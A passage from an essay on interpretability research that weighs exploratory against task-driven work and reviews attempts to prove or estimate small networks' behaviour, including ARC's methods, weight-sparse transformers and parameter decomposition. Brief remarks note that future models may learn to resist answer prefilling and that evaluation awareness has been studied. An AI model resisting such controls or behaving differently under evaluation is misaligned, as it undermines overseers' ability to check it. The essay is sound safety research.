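The choice of model also affects how useful exploration is. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought that researchers should work mostly on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known property), because future systems will differ from present ones in ways that researchers can imitate. For example, smarter models will probably learn to resist having the start of their answer written for them, and researchers could train a model to do that now. Nanda agreed that this is a good way to test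 a specific prediction, but he doubted that exploring a model organism freely would lead to useful discoveries. The commenter largely accepted this. Nanda's doubt seems right, since an unexpected pattern in a model organism may only be a side effect of its training.

### Is there too much curiosity?

Google DeepMind's team claims that curiosity-driven research is over-supplied. It argues that researchers choose this work partly because they enjoy it, so more of them will do it than its value justifies. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of this research there is or how much there should be. The team has the impression that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven science, but it hasn't counted the projects. It also concedes that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

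The right amount of curiosity-driven work also depends on what people want from the field. Bau thinks researchers do too little to help people learn from AI systems, and more safety tasks wouldn't fix that. Potts recommends that the field diversify away from AI safety, partly to attract more good researchers. Someone who mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe could agree that both have identified valuable work and still want less of it than they do.

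An illustration with invented numbers shows how sensitive the answer is to the chance of success. Suppose a field can run 50 exploratory projects, each with a 2% chance of a payoff of 100, or 50 task-driven projects, each with a 50% chance of a payoff of 3. The expected totals are:

- exploratory: 50 × 0.02 × 100 = 100
- task-driven: 50 × 0.50 × 3 = 75

Exploration has the higher expected total, even though there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that all 50 projects fail. But if each project's chance of success is 1% instead of 2%, the expected total for exploration falls to 50, below that of the task-driven projects. The two totals are equal at 1.5%.

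Nobody can estimate the chance of a breakthrough precisely enough to distinguish 2% from 1%. Fifty projects would produce an average of one breakthrough at 2% and half of one at 1%, so a field that had run fifty and seen one breakthrough, or none, could easily have either rate. Distinguishing the two would take records of hundreds of projects, including the failures. The historical studies of basic research don't provide this rate for interpretability.

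The illustration also assumes that all exploratory projects are equally promising. Suppose instead that 25 of them have a 3% chance of success and the other 25 have a 1% chance. The average is still 2%, and the expected total is still 100. But if the researchers on the 25 weaker projects switch to task-driven work, the expected total rises to 75 + 37.5 = 112.5, which is more than either kind of research would produce alone. So Google DeepMind can be right that the next researcher should choose a task even if exploration produces more on average.

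The 36% risk calculation also assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, but researchers often work from the same ideas. One longtime critic of interpretability, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, blamed the dominance of one approach on the community's "genius worship" of Olah. Whether or not that is fair, many projects depended on sparse autoencoders and were disappointing for similar reasons. Fifty projects that all rely on one idea are closer to a single large bet, so researchers need to explore different things for the field to get the benefits of exploration.

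### Short timelines and AI researchers

If AGI arrives within a few years, a breakthrough that takes a decade will come too late. In the illustration, a 50% chance that an exploratory payoff comes too late lowers the expected total as much as cutting the chance of success from 2% to 1%. This is a strong argument against slow research, but not all exploratory research is slow. Anthropic ran the evaluation-awareness experiments during an assessment and used the result in that same assessment, and the Assistant project found its main direction after a month or two. Both were fast enough for someone who wants results within two years, although neither had a practical goal at the start.

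AI systems may also change how much exploration the field can do. They did much of the routine work in the Assistant project. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the list of characters and the prompts, and other models judged the responses and played the users. People inspected the transcripts and worked out what the main directions meant. Google DeepMind counts investigations that agents can carry out for researchers as one of the field's successes, and suggests teaching agents to do interpretability as a promising area.

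Agents may be better suited to task-driven work, because they can use a score to tell whether they are improving. That would give people more reason to focus on choosing the questions, rather than leave basic science to later AI systems and concentrate on urgent problems now. Cheap agents could also make long shots more attractive. If they could run ten times as many exploratory projects on the same budget, even a 1% chance of success would give an expected total of 500 in the illustration, although task-driven projects would probably become cheaper too. Agents would also produce many more plausible but false leads, like the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small, so how much exploration is worth doing would depend partly on how quickly people could check the results.

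## Whether reverse engineering can deliver guarantees

Since 2024, researchers have tried to turn explanations of very small networks into guarantees. Their results are the best available evidence on whether full reverse engineering could provide the strong assurance some of its defenders hope for.

### What a guarantee has to specify

A guarantee about a network *M* has to name the inputs it covers, define a score for the outputs, and give a limit that the score can't cross. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this form:

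average of f(x, M(x)), over inputs x drawn from D ≥ b

Here *D* is the distribution of inputs, *f* is the score, and *b* is the proven lower bound on the average score. If *f* is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a bad one, the chance of a bad output is at most 1 − *b*.

It is trivial to prove that a model's accuracy is at least zero, so a guarantee is useful only if the bound *b* is high and *D* includes the situations people worry about. A guarantee against bad outputs also requires a precise definition of a bad output, which is easy to give for arithmetic and very hard to give for deception.

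A proof holds with certainty, unlike the statistical bounds from random testing. But it covers only the inputs in *D*, so a proof about ordinary conversations wouldn't extend to a situation that never comes up in them.

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer and one attention head. On average, the models are right 99.92% of the time.

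The simplest proof runs a model on every possible input. There are 64 choices for each of the four numbers, so the number of inputs is

64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216

A computer can check every possible input and find the exact accuracy. But each additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, and with ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one just below it. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but one of these is the largest number in only about one sequence in 7,000.

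The first shortcut uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose a sequence contains the largest number, a different number in last place, and two other distractors. If the model would answer correctly with either of those two distractors alone, it also answers correctly with both. A proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers hardly affects these models' answers, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of checking each one. That leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers, with a few cases to check for each.

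An even shorter proof checks only pairs of numbers, of which there are at most 64², or 4,096. This requires the whole explanation. For example, some versions replace the attention calculation with a single direction that represents a number's size. The proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. The usual practice is to replace unexplained parts with their averages.

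| Proof goes through | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The shortest proof has a much weaker bound, even with a trick that separates a component's average from its variation before assuming the worst case. Without that trick, its bound was only 34.9%.

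This supports ambitious interpretability, since understanding the mechanism made the proofs much shorter. Among proofs of the same length, the bound also tended to be tighter for models whose attention calculation was closer to the single-direction description. A proved bound is a much stricter internal metric than reconstruction error, because a plausible but false explanation might reduce the error but can't produce a valid proof of something untrue.

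The bounds are still far too loose for safety. A lower bound of 95.31% on accuracy allows as many as 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, but the average model makes about 13,000. You could also estimate the model's accuracy more precisely by testing a few thousand random sequences. A proof would be most valuable for ruling out very rare failures, which would require a bound much closer to 100%.

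### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify errors with no apparent structure as the main obstacle to better bounds. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices. When the researchers replaced each matrix with a simple approximation, the individual errors were small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound worthless.

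Suppose a calculation adds up 100 errors, each equal to +1 or −1 at random. They mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 10 in either direction. But someone who can't prove that they cancel has to allow for a total as large as 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a neural network. If so, even researchers who understood every meaningful part of a model might be unable to prove much about it.

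They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has taken this approach. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, an earlier note on a similar model, Wu (2024) set out to estimate the model's accuracy from an explanation of how it works. Such an estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't strictly a guarantee, but making one doesn't require assuming that every error is as harmful as possible.

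### What would count as a full explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases, in January 2026 in response to the debate over pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. The set contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

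For ARC, explaining a model's performance means estimating it from the weights by reasoning about the model's structure instead of running the model on examples. ARC's practical test of an estimate is whether it is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its harder test, which it calls surprise accounting, measures how many coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained.

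The smallest model ARC discusses has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers and has to point to the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that the possible inputs divide into six regions, in each of which the model compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. In four regions the answer is always right. In the other two, the multiples differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the model can go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. The predicted error rate is

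1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. Matching this precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

Surprise accounting measures, in bits, how surprising the facts this explanation depends on are. One bit is as surprising as correctly calling a coin toss. ARC checked the signs of ten parameters and the sizes of four, for 14 bits, and which multiple was larger in four regions, for another 4. In the remaining two regions, the multiples matched to one part in 2¹¹, which adds 22 bits and brings the total to 40. ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits of optimization to select these weights from all the possible ones. Training therefore accounts for all the coincidences, and ARC considers the explanation complete.

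The next model has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every region would no longer count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this model, the largest for which it makes that claim.

Researchers could not fully explain a model with only 432 parameters. It has sixteen neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number up to a certain point, and others compare recent numbers with the largest so far, leaving out a particular one. Building on this idea, the researchers made a more accurate network by hand, which is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the original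 model's other eleven neurons, which have many more connections, to anything in the handmade network.

ARC challenged others to estimate this model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and said success on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough. Volunteers have made some progress. One found that the activity of four neurons depends mainly on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the model's internal state follows a spiral whose angle indicates a position in the list, and that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy. Both said that their explanations were incomplete and that they had not produced the required estimate.

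### Estimates for networks that have learned nothing

ARC's clearest success since then involves untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of network without attention) with random weights. They estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it.

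Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. It keeps track of each neuron's average and of how the neurons vary together. For more accuracy, it also tracks quantities called higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For a network with *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons each, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the average squared error is at most

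c × (L/n)ᴷ

where *K* is the highest order the method tracks and *c* is a constant that depends on *K*. Wide, shallow networks are therefore the easiest. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. (It was often slower in actual running time, because the researchers hadn't optimized it for the hardware.)

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Testing a network on *N* random inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in *N*. With a similar amount of computation, Wu and colleagues could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times lower than one in *N* to within 30%. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how developers might use such estimates in training. Ordinary training may never encounter a rare but catastrophic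 situation, in which case it does nothing to prevent it. Developers could still take the situation into account by training the model against an estimate computed from its weights. So far, ARC has shown only that this kind of training is possible on a simple problem, where it did no better than ordinary training.

ARC compares handling random networks to the "base case" of a proof by induction, and expects the next step, extending the method to trained networks, to be much harder. Training can make particular departures from a bell curve important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The theorems also concern the average error over random networks, so they don't guarantee that the estimate for any one network is accurate.

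Even random networks remain difficult when they are deep. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to estimate the outputs of networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The conjectured formula may explain this, because the ratio *L/n* was 1/8 in the contest but 1/64 in the network where ARC's method did well. In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry relays another team's finding that a perfect version of the standard formulas would have placed only about fifth. For the second phase, the organizers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which brings the ratio back to 1/64.

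The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) program complicates the argument that only reverse engineering could provide strong assurance. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". *Competing with sampling* contrasts the usual aim of partial, human understanding with ARC's aim of "full, algorithmic understanding", in which an algorithm uses the network's structure and no person has to understand it. If this works, developers could get much of the assurance that defenders of ambitious interpretability want, without the human explanation that Gao wants.

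ARC published the general method in 2022, but says it discovered the details that made the method accurate only because it had reoriented its research around beating a baseline, random sampling. This supports Google DeepMind's belief in frequent, objective feedback. It also supports Gao, since the feedback came from a mathematical problem about networks and not from a practical safety task.

### Training a network to have few connections

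Another way to make reverse engineering easier is to train a network that is simpler inside. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

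Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the network an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes information. They then trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task below a target. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over all the training text.

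This is a stricter test than the one Wang and colleagues used for the name-completion circuit in 2022. They took their averages from similar sentences, so the parts outside the circuit still contained information about the grammar. The new circuits have to work without that information. They were about sixteen times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving everything else in place badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

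The circuit for closing quotation marks is simple enough to describe completely. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction would count as a proxy task under Google DeepMind's broad definition, so the best example of ambitious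 reverse engineering also does well by the pragmatists' standard.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* uses these results to measure progress since 2022. The name-completion circuit contained 26 whole attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left out the layers between them. The new work uses about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviors that Gao considers roughly as complex. This is impressive, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained models to be easy to explain. The team also interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Gao acknowledges the difference in models, but guesses that his team's methods can be extended to existing ones.

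His team has taken a first step in that direction by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

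Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also an unsolved problem. The researchers hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, or to explain only a narrow but important part of a larger model's behavior, such as deception.

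None of this work provides a guarantee yet. A circuit's average performance doesn't establish how it behaves in the worst case, which a proof has to cover. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in a circuit will require some form of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs. Gao also says that every technique, his own included, scores zero on the strictest metrics. Sparse models might still be a good place to attempt proofs, because fewer small errors add up in a neuron with few connections.

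Two studies give mixed evidence. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models. This is encouraging because Gao had said that randomly chosen connections were usually much harder to interpret than those in his circuits. But results for ordinary models still depend heavily on how researchers remove parts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests four automated methods of finding circuits on the name-completion task. For three of them, the count in one comparison went from 0 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 when the researchers replaced removed parts with zeros instead of averages.

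### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find simple parts in an existing network without training a new one. Sparse autoencoders split up a network's activations, but parameter decomposition splits up its weights. Researchers look for a sum

W ≈ W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ

in which every part is simple and the network needs only a few parts for any given input. Each part would ideally be one mechanism, such as the machinery for recalling a particular kind of fact.

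Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others introduced the first version in January 2025. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published an improved version, stochastic parameter decomposition, that June. For each input, it assigns every part an importance *g* between 0 and 1. During training, it multiplies each part by a random number between *g* and 1 and checks whether the network's output stays the same. The output should therefore stay the same whether a part with an importance of zero is present, absent or somewhere in between, even when many other unimportant parts change at the same time.

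This is a more demanding test than removing everything outside a circuit once, and closer to what a guarantee requires. But the method tries random combinations rather than the worst ones. The 2025 results also came from toy networks and models only slightly larger than those the first version could handle. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* calls the approach a promising alternative. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still said the field had yet to identify an interpretable way to divide up the weights of ordinary models.

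### Backup parts

Networks often compensate when researchers remove one of their parts, which is known as self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are the standard example. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair in several families of language models, not just on the name-completion task. It was imperfect and varied a lot from one prompt to another, and sometimes the models overcorrected. One cause is that these models rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an output, so removing one contribution can make the others larger.

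Self-repair makes ablation misleading. Suppose a network has two paths that can each produce the same answer. If you remove either path alone, the answer stays the same, so you may conclude that neither matters. You have to remove both to see that they do. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can test all of these, but they can't test all 2¹⁴⁴ possible combinations of heads.

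Self-repair doesn't rule out guarantees, because a proof about an intact network doesn't depend on how the network behaves when damaged. But a proof that a model will never produce a certain output has to cover every path to that output, including paths that are normally inactive, so even a correct explanation of the main path may not be enough.

### Many layers and long tasks

The model that finds the largest of four numbers has one layer, while large language models have dozens. Each layer works on the outputs of the previous ones, so an approximation in one layer introduces errors into all the layers after it. Networks may also spread a single computation over several layers, so researchers couldn't check it in any one place. The proofs by Gross and colleagues became loose within a single layer, and ARC's estimates for random networks also got worse with depth.

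Current AI systems add another kind of depth, because they write thousands of words of reasoning and use tools before they finish a task. The model picks each token partly at random and then reads it as part of its next input. If the chance of a bad step is at most *p* at every step, whatever came before, then over *T* steps

chance of at least one bad step ≤ T × p

The chance of an error somewhere in a task is at most the sum of the error bounds at each step. For a task of 10,000 tokens, keeping that sum below one in 1,000 requires a bound of about one in ten million per token. Gross and colleagues proved that a model's accuracy was at least 95.31%, which allows an error rate of up to 4.69%. With a bound that loose at each step, the sum would exceed 100% after 22 steps and guarantee nothing.

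The condition "whatever came before" is also hard to satisfy. A proof must specify which inputs it covers, but a model that browses the web or runs programs can receive almost any input, depending partly on its own actions. Someone could try to prove that the model behaves well on every possible text, which would be extraordinarily difficult, or to describe how the outside world will respond, which nobody can do accurately. Even a complete explanation of the network would solve only part of this problem.

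### How far the best-explained models are from the frontier

Leading AI companies generally don't publish the size of their models, so any estimate of the gap is rough. For reference, Kimi K2, an openly available model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

| Network | Parameters | What researchers have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of three numbers | 32 | A more or less full explanation |
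| Second-largest of ten numbers | 432 | A partial explanation |
| Largest of four numbers | 8,320 | A proof of about 95% accuracy |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Circuits for particular behaviors |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | No comparable explanation or proof |

The figure of 8,320 follows from the dimensions Gross and colleagues give for their model. Kimi K2 is about 31 billion times as large as the largest model ARC claims to understand more or less fully, and about 120 million times as large as the one with a proof of its accuracy.

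The number of parameters is a crude measure of how hard a model is to analyze. Researchers proved something useful about a model with 8,320 parameters but couldn't fully explain one with 432. Both have a single layer, but the smaller model applies its layer ten times, once for each number it reads, and each result depends on the one before. The proof also didn't have to explain all of the larger model's workings. The random network on which ARC's method beat sampling has 327,680 parameters. It was easier to analyze than the 432-parameter model because it was untrained, which suggests that the main difficulty is the structure training creates.

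Going from 32 parameters to a trillion takes about 35 doublings. If the largest fully explained model doubled in size every year, researchers would reach today's largest open models around 2060, and even if it doubled every month, they would need almost three years. But progress may be less gradual. ARC hopes to find an algorithm that works on any trained network, which would save researchers from having to explain each larger model by hand.
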